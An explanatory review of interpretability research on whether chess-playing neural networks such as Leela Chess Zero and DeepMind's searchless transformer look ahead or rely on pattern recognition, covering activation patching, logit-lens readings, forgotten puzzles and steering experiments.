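Jenner made a similar point in a comment on p.b.'s article. He guessed that many of the problems were too hard for the network and that it often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural. This would explain the modest forecasts. He had designed his own difficulty filter to exclude such cases, so that a correct move from Leela's network would be better evidence that it had detected the tactic.

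Jenner made several predictions about p.b.'s problems that would support this explanation:

- The patching and ablation experiments would show smaller effects than on his own puzzles.
- The small network would often give the correct first move a non-trivial probability.
- Leela's network would be much less confident in its moves.
- Even after finding the first move, it would often get a later one wrong.

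He offered to test these if p.b. shared the problems. Neither seems to have published the results. The prediction about later moves would be especially easy to check, since p.b. required only a correct first move to count a problem as solved. A network that had found a mate in three before playing the first move should usually be able to complete it.

p.b. had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this was adversarial. If two networks learn similar patterns, they should fail on many of the same problems. Choosing problems that defeat the small network would therefore make failures by the large one more likely, and critics could blame the filter for any failures p.b. reported. Jenner didn't face this objection because he was studying the large network's successes. His filter made those successes harder to achieve, though it also restricted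 his claim to an unusual set of positions.

By the end of the exchange, p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. p.b. accepted that the results were compatible with a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition and is occasionally helped by look-ahead. But p.b. thought the experiment ruled out calculation as a substantial part of the network's skill at solving puzzles or forecasting results. Jenner thought the set of problems was too unusual to support that conclusion, but he considered it quite plausible that look-ahead supplies only a small part of the network's strength.

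In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always happens, because switching circuits off completely is probably hard for a network, but that it often has little influence. When heuristics already give the right answer, disrupting the look-ahead wouldn't change the move. This guess would explain why the effects are weaker in ordinary positions, but it also makes look-ahead harder to rule out, because finding no effect would not show that look-ahead is absent.

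### Stored knowledge or an algorithm?

Some of the disagreement is about what would count as an algorithm. p.b. accepts that there may be a continuum between pattern recognition and search, but thinks it must have a turning point. A pattern recogniser improves by storing more knowledge, while a search algorithm needs less of it, so as training pushes a network towards search, the network should start replacing stored patterns with a general method. p.b. compares this to grokking, in which a network on a toy task first memorises its examples and much later switches to a general rule, but doubts that anything like this happens in Leela.

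Jenner imagined a different scale, running from a look-up table that stores the right move for every position to an exhaustive tree search with no heuristics. Leela's network is far from both ends. This scale has no obvious turning point, because a program needs less stored knowledge as soon as it moves away from the look-up table. Jenner said that on p.b.'s terms he would probably put Leela below the turning point, since he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He therefore preferred to claim that the network has a particular structure, in which it represents and uses future moves, without deciding whether it "reasons".

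p.b. meant something more deliberate by search, a process of going through possible outcomes. In the comments under Jenner's post, p.b. pointed out that people can do both. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice in the running example instantly in a fast game, recognising the pattern and checking its conditions without calculating. Calculation takes effort, and lets people find things they could not have predicted from experience. In a sufficiently forced line, it can find very deep combinations, nearly all of which are new because there are so many possible ones.

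The running example doesn't require look-ahead even from a person. The difficulty filter rules out puzzles that one very weak network can solve, but it can't rule out those that a strong player would recognise at a glance. A network with 280 times as many parameters as that one could have learned far more patterns.

### Heuristics built on heuristics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* makes a broader version of the objection. It treats a neural network as many simple functions learned from training data, such as logical rules, arithmetic and look-ups. Each layer contains many of these heuristics, and later layers combine their outputs. The network can generalise by combining them in ways that never occurred in training.

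Some evidence from chess and other board games supports this view. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks with residual connections, including transformers, tend to add together the results of many shallow circuits and improve their predictions gradually. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* cites OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello that seems to predict legal moves with a collection of heuristics. It also warns that this kind of evidence may be misleading, because researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures.

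Failures in rare positions can help reveal such a collection. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes positions in which Leela Zero, a Go program, can't tell whether its opponent is about to capture a large group of stones. A general counting procedure would handle these cases. The commenter concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work but fail in rare configurations. p.b. expects the same of Leela Chess Zero, and expects it to fail when an unusual piece can defend against a familiar mate.

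The bag-of-heuristics view doesn't necessarily conflict with look-ahead. One heuristic could record that a rook can reach h4, another that it would give check from there, and a third could raise the score of the sacrifice. If the network combined the same heuristics for other pieces, squares and mates, that would amount to look-ahead. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* accepts that networks may search or plan in this way, and is undecided whether Leela learned general look-ahead or specialised patterns. It also concedes that anything can be broken down into heuristics if the collection is large enough, which makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable. It does make one testable claim, that people could understand the resulting heuristics.

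### Tests that could separate the two accounts

p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which researchers train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but remove one type of combination from the mate-prediction data. The network would still learn to play the combination. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow those moves, see that they end in mate and predict it correctly. If it relies on patterns, it should fail, because it has never learned to connect this combination with mate.

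Jenner doubted that the result would be clear. He expected the network to pass if only a narrow combination was missing from the training data, because similar ones would remain. He was less sure about a broad category such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen traps the king behind its own pawns. Even then, the network might pass if both outputs drew on the same layers, since what it learned about choosing the moves could carry over to predicting the mate. A convincing test would need a broad category and outputs that share little computation. p.b. acknowledged in the September article that clear proof would require control over the training data or much better interpretability methods.

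Another of p.b.'s ideas was to fine-tune Leela's network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one of them mated. Many ordinary patterns would be useless because the opponent no longer defends, so a network with a general way of looking ahead should adapt much more easily than one that relied on those patterns. But p.b. expected the result to be hard to interpret, and Jenner in effect agreed. He thought Leela would learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition, such as recognizing a mate.

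The helpmate test also depends on what kind of search the network might have learned. A search with an explicit goal could be redirected by replacing "win the game" with "reach this mate together". In his post, Jenner argued that search in Leela would probably be specific to chess and rely on many heuristics, and that it might not explicitly represent the goal of winning. He thought it quite unlikely that the network has a search procedure with a replaceable goal, though the group didn't look for one. A network that struggled with helpmates might therefore still look ahead in ordinary chess, using methods that assume the opponent resists.

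Nobody appears to have published the helpmate experiment. The closest test of altered conditions comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. They removed every training position that had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise when pawns promote. They then tested the network on these and other unfamiliar positions, without any fine-tuning:

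| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with the excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.73% | not measured |
| 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | not measured |

The network solved puzzles with the excluded combinations almost as well as ordinary ones. This counts against a rigid list of memorised positions, but flexible patterns could also explain the result, since an extra queen often has little to do with the combination. In the last row, the network matched Stockfish's choice only 2% of the time, but it didn't necessarily play badly, because many moves probably win in positions so favourable to White.

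Full games under changed conditions were harder for the network. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, it came fifth in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, down from third in standard chess. On Lichess, where it faced humans as well as bots, it did about as well at Chess960 as at standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish can search equally well from any starting position, while humans rely more on familiar patterns, which would explain the difference.

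They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, against a version of Stockfish adapted for the game. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though its usual aim of checkmate was impossible. Mészáros and colleagues say it learned that capturing pieces is advantageous, which ordinary chess would already have taught it. These results seem to come more from partly transferable knowledge than from a search that can take on a new goal. They don't settle the dispute about Leela, because this network is different from Leela and much weaker, and nobody examined its internal state.

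A more direct test of p.b.'s objection would take the puzzles used to study Leela and change which pieces can defend. Jenner and colleagues already generate a few hundred altered versions of each puzzle, and they report almost always finding one that changes Leela's preferred move but barely affects the small network. Leela therefore responds to at least one subtle obstacle in nearly every puzzle, but because they select for changes it responds to, they don't measure how many it misses.

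Researchers could use Stockfish to find all the altered positions in which the combination fails, then measure how often Leela's network still plays it. If the network relies on patterns, it should miss unusual defenders, such as the bishop that drops back from d2 to h6, much more often than common ones that are equally far away. If it follows the moves, its errors should depend much less on how rare the defender is than on how many moves pass before the defence appears.

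## Why does the network sometimes find the winning move and play another?

Leela's network sometimes plays the wrong move even though its earlier layers favored the winning one. In one puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. Without the contributions of its last two layers, the network would give this move a probability of 88%. The full network gives it 6% and retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing by the equivalent of about five pawns.

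In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (August 2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek reported reversals like this as one sign that the network's move preferences change unevenly from layer to layer, but they didn't identify a cause. In the 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they focus on the reversals. They repeat the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and argue that look-ahead finds the winning move, but a learned preference for safe play overrides it in the last layers.

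### Reading a move from each layer

The probabilities for earlier layers come from the *logit lens*, a technique that applies a network's output head to its internal state partway through. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for language models. In most current language models, each layer only adds its result to the residual stream, so an experimenter can pass the residual stream after layer 8, for example, directly to the output head. This is equivalent to running the whole network with all later layers' contributions set to zero.

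Leela's network needs an extra step because it normalises the residual stream twice in every layer. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is a square's vector on entering layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell=\text{norm}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1}+\text{attention}_\ell\big),\qquad h_\ell=\text{norm}\big(\alpha h'_\ell+\text{feedforward}_\ell\big),$$

where $\alpha\approx2.34$. The normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. A vector taken after layer 8 has not been through the normalisations of layers 9 to 14, but the policy head learned to work with vectors that have.

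Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and feed-forward terms to zero in the later layers but kept the normalisations and their learned factors:

$$h'_\ell=\text{norm}(\alpha h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=\text{norm}(\alpha h'_\ell).$$

The factor $\alpha$ now makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The analysis also removes the learned constants, treating them as contributions of the later layers. Keeping the constants changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and leaves the set of reversals almost the same.

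Other versions of the logit lens train an extra component for each layer to translate its state into the final output. That would be a poor choice here, because the training would penalise the disagreements between intermediate and final layers that the researchers wanted to study.

The logit lens shows what the network would play if the later layers added nothing, so it can miss information the network has already computed. For example, information about the rook's mate on h4 can't affect the lens's reading for the knight's move to g6 until an attention head copies it to g6 or the knight's starting square.

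### Strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each layer plays by holding a tournament between versions of the network read out at different depths. Every pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings, with each version always choosing its most probable move. They set the rating scale by including the Leela policy network that Ruoss and colleagues had rated at 2292. They also ran each version as a bot on Lichess.

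| Read out after | Tournament rating | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 954 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

The last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 rating points gained in the tournament, or 60%. Between layers 5 and 10, the rating rises by less than 100 points. The August 2025 version connected the sharp rise from layer 12 with L12H12, the look-ahead head. The rise does begin in that head's layer, but many other components also act in these layers, and the ratings don't measure L12H12's contribution separately.

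The network's ranking of the legal moves also changes late. In the early layers it correlates negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In the language models used for comparison, the ranking approaches its final order almost steadily.

The network also abandons moves in puzzles it solves, such as the knight sacrifice, but there the abandoned move is wrong. After layer 4, the network gives 69% to a rook move to c4 that attacks Black's queen and only 0.1% to the sacrifice. The sacrifice first takes the lead after layer 9, with 15%, and rises to 53% after layer 12. It falls to 33% after layer 13, while a quiet pawn move gains, and finishes at 71%.

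### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one whose solution is the top move at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found such puzzles in the main network, in the version that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned, and in four other Leela networks of different sizes and training generations. The experiments on what causes the forgetting use only the main network.

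For those experiments, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the Lichess database, using a filter like the one in Jenner and colleagues' 2024 study. A weak network had to give the right first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. These thresholds are stricter than the 10% and 50% in the 2024 study, although Sandmann and colleagues describe the criteria as the same. Leela's network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish the combination if someone else played the first move.

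The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, meaning the player falls below their starting material balance at some point in the line. The first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead.

The size of the reversal varies a great deal, as five of the paper's examples show:

| Winning move | Highest earlier probability | After layer 13 | Final | Move the network plays |
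|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 88% (layer 12) | 31% | 6% | Queen retreats to c8 (37%) |
| Rook takes on g4 | 88% (layer 10) | 61% | 12% | Rook gives check on f1 (40%) |
| Rook takes on g7 | 83% (layer 10) | 51% | 32% | King steps to f1 (53%) |
| Queen takes on c8 | 73% (layer 5) | 54% | 29% | Queen takes on a7 (64%) |
| Queen takes on b1 | 63% (layer 0) | 57% | 36.0% | Pawn advances to b5 (36.1%) |

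In the last example, the solution's probability is only about a tenth of a percentage point below that of the move played, so "forgotten" is an exaggeration. In the second, Stockfish evaluates the rook check on f1 as about equal, so the network gives up a win but doesn't blunder into a loss. Examples like the first most need explaining. There, the winning move loses most of its probability between layers 12 and 13, then most of the rest in the final layer.

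The network's value head seems at first to identify the winning move even when the network plays another. When the researchers play each legal move on the board and run the network again, the value head rates the position after the solution highest in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, it puts the probability of a win at 99.8% after that move and at most 0.3% after any other.

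But these forecasts come from a new run of the network on a position where the hardest move has already been played. In the puzzle's starting position, the value head's forecast does not reflect the win either. It gives an average winning chance of 21.6% over the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% over solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, the forecast is 1.4%.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low forecasts by comparing them with the moves the network would play. If $\pi(m)$ is the final probability of move $m$ and $W(m)$ is the forecast chance of winning after it, a consistent value head should forecast

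$$\hat W=\sum_m \pi(m)\,W(m).$$

This sum averages 23.0% over the forgotten puzzles, close to the direct forecast of 21.6%. The solution gets an average probability of 16.9% and contributes more than half of the sum. Most of the rest comes from moves that Stockfish rates as roughly equal. The value head therefore forecasts the result as if the network will probably play a move other than the solution.

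The two outputs agree, but this makes it harder to say that the network has "found" the win. When people find a forced mate, they know they are winning. Leela's network can rank the mating move first at an intermediate layer and still forecast a loss, so favouring the move internally doesn't mean the network has evaluated the position as won.

### Is look-ahead still active?

A failure of look-ahead would largely explain why the network plays the wrong move in forgotten puzzles. To check for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated on those puzzles the three tests that Jenner and colleagues had used on solved ones: patching squares, cutting an attention weight and training a probe.

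Patching the forgotten puzzles required a new rule for choosing corrupted positions. The original rule requires the correct move's probability to fall below 10%, but in many of these puzzles it is already below 10%. The new rule instead requires the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. Suitable corruptions existed for 7,460 of the 8,648 puzzles, and 5,597 puzzles remained after those with overlapping squares of interest were removed. As in solved puzzles, patching the target squares of the first and later moves does far more damage than patching other squares.

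They also counted the puzzles in which the effect appears. They called look-ahead "present" if patching the third move's target square lowered the correct move's log odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did. It is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles. This threshold is fairly easy to pass, because a random square usually has nothing to do with the combination. The 2024 baseline was stricter because it used the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle.

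The second test cuts the attention weight in head L12H12 from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, similar to the effect in solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, the final probability of the winning move falls from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds reduction of 1.79. The head still raises the winning move's score, even though the network plays another move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* also linked L12H17 and L13H3 to look-ahead, and these heads show a similar pattern. L11H10 and L11H13 show no visible effect.

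Probes identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes trained on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten set. The researchers had to give the probe the correct first move's target square, because the network's own first move is wrong, so the 79% accuracy shows that the probe can recover the continuation when it is given that square.

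A look-ahead mechanism can therefore be active without determining the move played. The 2024 experiments couldn't have shown this, because they used only puzzles the network solves. A wrong move is also weak evidence that look-ahead is absent, which matters for p.b.'s argument from the network's failures on composed problems. However, the tests are the same as before, so their results are ambiguous in the same way. If the mechanism actually recognises multi-move patterns, then the network is overriding a recognised pattern in these puzzles.

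### Lucky hits among many layers

The definition of a forgotten puzzle gives the network a chance to be right at every intermediate layer. The network's preferred move changes often between layers, so some layers will pick the right move for poor reasons.

In the f1 puzzle, the capture on f1 is already the top move after layer 0, with 46%, and the next three moves are also queen captures. The network can hardly have worked out a mating combination after one round of attention. More likely, it has a crude preference for captures, which will often lead it to the solution of a puzzle because solutions so often start with a capture.

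Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that their set may include positions that don't involve look-ahead. They tested how often an intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, using the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present by their definition and the correct move ranks first after layer 13. They cut the L12H12 weight and read the move from layer 13 again. They also repeated the test with the weights in both L12H12 and L13H3 cut, because L13H3 partly compensates for the loss of L12H12.

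| What they cut | Correct move no longer on top | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12: weight from third move's target to first's | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| L12H12: all 4,095 other weights | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| L12H12: largest other weight | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| L12H12 and L13H3: weight from third move's target to first's | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| L12H12 and L13H3: largest other weight in each | 7.5% | 1.7% |

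The controls displace the correct move as the top choice fairly often because its lead is often narrow. The correct move's median probability at this layer is only 39%. The second column of results is less sensitive to narrow leads and shows a much clearer difference. Cutting the look-ahead links in both heads has a large effect in about a quarter of the puzzles, compared with fewer than 2% for the control.

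Luck therefore can't explain all the intermediate solutions. In a substantial minority of these puzzles, the correct move ranks first only because information about the third move reaches the first move's target square. The researchers reasonably treat the percentages as lower bounds, since the information can also travel by other routes. But this doesn't show that look-ahead accounts for the remaining cases, some of which may depend on simpler features of the position.

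The test also leaves out the puzzles where luck is most likely. The correct move is on top after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, or 44%. In the other 56%, it led at an earlier layer but had lost the lead by then. The patching results suggest that look-ahead supports the correct move in many of those puzzles too, but they don't show that look-ahead put it on top. If the early lead came from a general bias toward captures, then the later layers didn't discard a solution found by look-ahead when they demoted the move.

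### A late preference for safe play

The network usually replaces a forcing move with a quiet one, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safety. To measure this, they used the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8 (2016), which separately scores features of a position, such as how safe each king is and which pieces each side threatens.

For a concept $c$, such as the safety of the player's own king, they calculated how much each legal move $m$ would change Stockfish's score, $\Delta c_m$. They then averaged the changes using the move probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$ read from layer $\ell$:

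$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king-safety score by 20 and a retreat raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 80% and the retreat 20%, the average change in the score is −14. If a later layer reverses those probabilities, the average rises to +4, and the later layer counts as favoring king safety more.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the network increasingly favours moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and it favours attacking moves less.

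By itself, this trend is weak evidence about forgotten puzzles. The later layers also play much better chess, and dealing with the opponent's threats is part of playing well. The measure uses only the position immediately after the move, so it doesn't distinguish sound sacrifices from unsound ones. A network that had only learned to stop making bad sacrifices would show the same shift towards safety.

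### Steering against caution

A stronger test is to reduce the preference for safety and see whether the solutions come back. Sandmann and colleagues did this by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's activations as it runs. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that concept. They averaged this direction over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get a single vector $\hat v$ of length one, then added it to every square:

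$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the steering. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the preference. The puzzles were not used to calculate the directions.

They tried 12 steering strengths at every layer on the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues. To avoid choosing a strength and testing it on the same puzzles, they picked the best one on a random half, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The best result came from weakening the concept of the opponent's threats at layer 13, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. When they also selected the concept and layer this way, the selected concept was always one of the four related to safety, and the share solved was 92.3%. Steering in random directions helped much less.

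They then applied a fixed version of this setting, with $\alpha=-0.5$, to the separate forgotten set, after removing 53 puzzles that also appeared among the 10,000. The network now solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. The intervention recovers most of the forgotten solutions without being tailored to any particular combination, so the network must still hold enough information about them at layer 13 for a general adjustment to change which move it plays.

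The results on the 10,000 puzzles show that the push also does something else. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Among the gains were 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures make it possible to work out roughly how many puzzles of each kind there were. If $F$ is the number of forgotten puzzles and $N$ the number that no layer solved, then

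$$F+N\approx1144,\qquad 0.624\,F+0.344\,N\approx519,$$

which gives about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solved. Steering therefore recovered about 280 of the first kind and 240 of the second. Nearly half of the gains came from puzzles in which there was no intermediate solution to restore.

Steering may make the network more likely to play forcing moves in general. This would help with puzzles even if nothing had been overridden, because their solutions are mostly captures, checks and sacrifices. The 129 losses fit this explanation, since some puzzles need a careful move. Another possibility is that look-ahead had supported the solution in many of the unsolved puzzles without ever ranking it first, so that less caution was enough to change the move played. Both could be true, and in either case the recovery rate can't serve as an estimate of how many forgotten puzzles a safety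 preference caused.

Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of the first explanation by measuring how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves. Concepts that distinguish these moves better also tend to work better for steering, with rank correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. But the concepts for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king all steer better than this relationship predicts, while the concept for the safety of the player's own king steers only slightly better. A preference for certain types of move therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

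Steering at a much earlier layer gives more direct evidence of an override. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king at layer 2 raises the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovers, the readings stay close to their usual course until late in the network, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appears in the final layer. Better calculation should have made the correct move more probable through the middle layers, so the steering mainly changes what the last layer does to the solution.

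How the last layer does this is unknown. Its feed-forward network has a far larger output than those in earlier layers, so it is a plausible place to look, but the researchers don't claim to have found the mechanism. They also haven't shown that the network has anything close to Stockfish's measure of safety.

It would also help to know how the steered network does in whole games. Bold play helps in puzzles because each has a winning move to find, but most positions in a game don't. The final layer demotes 3,781 solutions that layer 13 ranks first, but it also adds almost 600 points to the network's tournament rating, which suggests that caution may help more than it hurts.

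### What the training would have asked for

The network learned to copy the results of a search, so it may play the safe move in forgotten puzzles because the search would have preferred that move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would therefore have been the correct move. Layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles, as measured by the cross-entropy that training minimises.

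This rules out the possibility that the network is correctly copying a search that rejects the sacrifice. The caution could still come from training, which adjusts the same weights on millions of positions that probably reward safe moves far more often than sacrifices. A preference for safe moves can lower the average error across those positions and still lead to the wrong move in rare ones. The researchers think these puzzles most likely never occurred in training.

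The value head also misses the win that search finds, and its low forecasts are harder to reconcile with training. It learned from the results of games in which search chose the moves, and search nearly always favours the solution on these puzzles. If such positions had been in the training data, the player to move would presumably have won most of those games, not the 21.6% that the value head forecasts.

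In the full Leela engine, search corrects most of these mistakes. The value head gives an average 75.6% chance of winning after the winning move is played, so the search returns to that move. Finding it takes more visits with the final layer's move probabilities than with those from layer 13. In puzzles the network already solves, the final layer's probabilities work better.

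## Do other chess transformers that play without search look ahead?

Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead in chess networks comes from one network, T82-768x15x24h, and the copy of it that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned. Other networks also pick strong moves without a tree search. Researchers have examined several of them since 2024, but few have tested whether information about a later move affects the current one. The best evidence so far that these other networks look ahead comes from a handful of positions in a newer Leela network.

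### What "without search" can mean

Calling a chess network searchless usually means that no program explores a tree of positions while the network plays. Its training data may still come from a search. Leela's network, for example, can play without search, but it learned to copy the visit counts of a tree search. A model may also need no outside search because it has learned to write out possible continuations itself. A description of any system should therefore state whether a search runs during play, whether a search produced the training targets, and whether the designers built in or taught a search procedure.

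The systems called searchless differ on all of these. Ruoss and colleagues trained the DeepMind network on scores computed by Stockfish. *Chessformer* introduces Maia-3, a family of networks that learned to predict human moves in online blitz games. Its training targets therefore don't come from an engine's search, although they reflect some of the players' own calculation. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies Chess-GPT, a small language model that learned only from written lists of moves.

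Other researchers made look-ahead part of the training task. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2024) trained a model to write out a tree of continuations before it outputs a move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye et al., 2025) trained one to generate future positions together with the move.

| Network | Search during play | Search behind the training targets | Search procedure built in or taught |
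|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's T82 and BT4, policy head only | No | Yes, Leela's tree search | No |
| DeepMind's network | No tree, but one run per legal move | Yes, Stockfish | No |
| Maia-3 | No | No, human moves | No |
| Chess-GPT | No | No, records of human games | No |
| Schultz and colleagues' model | Optional outside search, or a tree it writes itself | Yes, Stockfish | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues' model | No outside tree, but it generates future positions | Yes, Stockfish | Yes |

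These differences affect what finding look-ahead would mean. In Leela's or DeepMind's network, it would show that training on the results of a search can produce some of the search's steps. In Maia-3, it would show that training on human moves is enough to produce look-ahead, while look-ahead in the last two models would be expected.

### DeepMind's network and its Stockfish labels

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This gave about 15.3 billion scores for 530 million positions, which would have taken some 8,864 days without parallel computing. Stockfish measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted it to a chance of winning:

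$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

An advantage of three pawns ($c=300$) becomes about 75%, and a forced mate of any length counts as 100%. In the running example, the training target for the knight sacrifice on g6 would be 100%, because Stockfish would find the rook's mate on h4. The target does not include the later rook move that makes the sacrifice win.

The researchers trained networks on three different targets:

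- An *action-value* network receives a position and one legal move and predicts the move's score. A program runs it once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest score.
- A *state-value* network predicts the score of a position. The program tries each legal move on the board and chooses the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
- A *behavioural cloning* network predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly, in one pass.

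Only behavioural cloning resembles Leela's policy head, where the network has to score every legal move in the same pass. With a state-value network, the program supplies one ply of look-ahead, since the network evaluates a board with the knight already on g6. An action-value network receives the move but not that board, so all its layers can work on a single candidate. A network that handles one candidate at a time might look ahead in a simpler way, and there is no particular reason to expect it to contain a copy of L12H12.

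Small networks of 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on action values, 77.5% with state values and 65.7% with behavioural cloning. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of action values to the amount of data, because each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value. Their main networks all predict action values. The largest has 270 million parameters and 16 layers, and solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, compared with 88.6% for Leela's policy network. Stockfish, which supplied the training labels, solved 99.8% and finished about 400 rating points higher in the tournament, using the same time limit as for the labels.

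The network also has trouble with repetition in ordinary play. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network can't detect when this is about to happen because its input contains only the current position. The researchers added a check that resets a move's score to 50% if the move would complete the repetition. This prevents an immediate draw, but not one that the opponent can force a few moves later.

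The other failure appears in completely winning positions. The network sorts scores into 128 equal bins, and the top bin contains every forced mate and, by the formula above, every advantage of more than about 13 pawns. In one game, a 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three by moving a knight to h6, but it moved a knight to d6, which left it with a mate in five. The network doesn't store its plans between moves and can drift from one winning plan to another until it makes a mistake. To prevent this, the program uses search in some winning positions. When the top five moves all score above 99%, it runs Stockfish and, if Stockfish also rates them as winning, plays Stockfish's choice among them.

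The missed mate in three is poor evidence of a failure to look ahead. Both knight moves had a training target of 100%, so the target didn't favor the shorter mate, even for a network that worked out both perfectly.

### Why its strength leaves the question open

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, and Ruoss and colleagues rightly conclude that the network can't have memorised the answers. They also say that large transformers can approximate sophisticated algorithms and are more than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. That conclusion depends on what "approximate" means. The network's scores resemble those of Stockfish's search, but this doesn't show that the network carries out any part of that search.

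New positions rule out a look-up table of boards, but not multi-move patterns, which also apply to boards that the network has never encountered.

The puzzle test also requires less planning than it seems to. The network has to find every move of the solution, but the program runs it again after each reply. For example, once the pawn has captured on g6, the rook move is a mate in one.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant, because a search inside the network would have to carry out its successive steps in successive layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth clearly helps up to a point, despite the odd result for four layers. But recognising complicated patterns also takes several layers, so the result doesn't favour look-ahead over pattern recognition.

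Activation patching would be more informative, and it should be feasible because the input gives each of the 64 squares its own place in the sequence. Recent reviews of chess interpretability, including Sandmann and colleagues' review, mention no such experiment on this network. One may still exist, but there is no known result for or against look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the conflict they found between look-ahead and caution may extend to DeepMind's network, since the two architectures are similar. They also argue that such a conflict doesn't depend on search, because any network that learns habits that are right on average can apply them in the wrong position, and without search nothing corrects the mistake. Their argument about habits is reasonable, but it applies only if the network has look-ahead for the habits to override.

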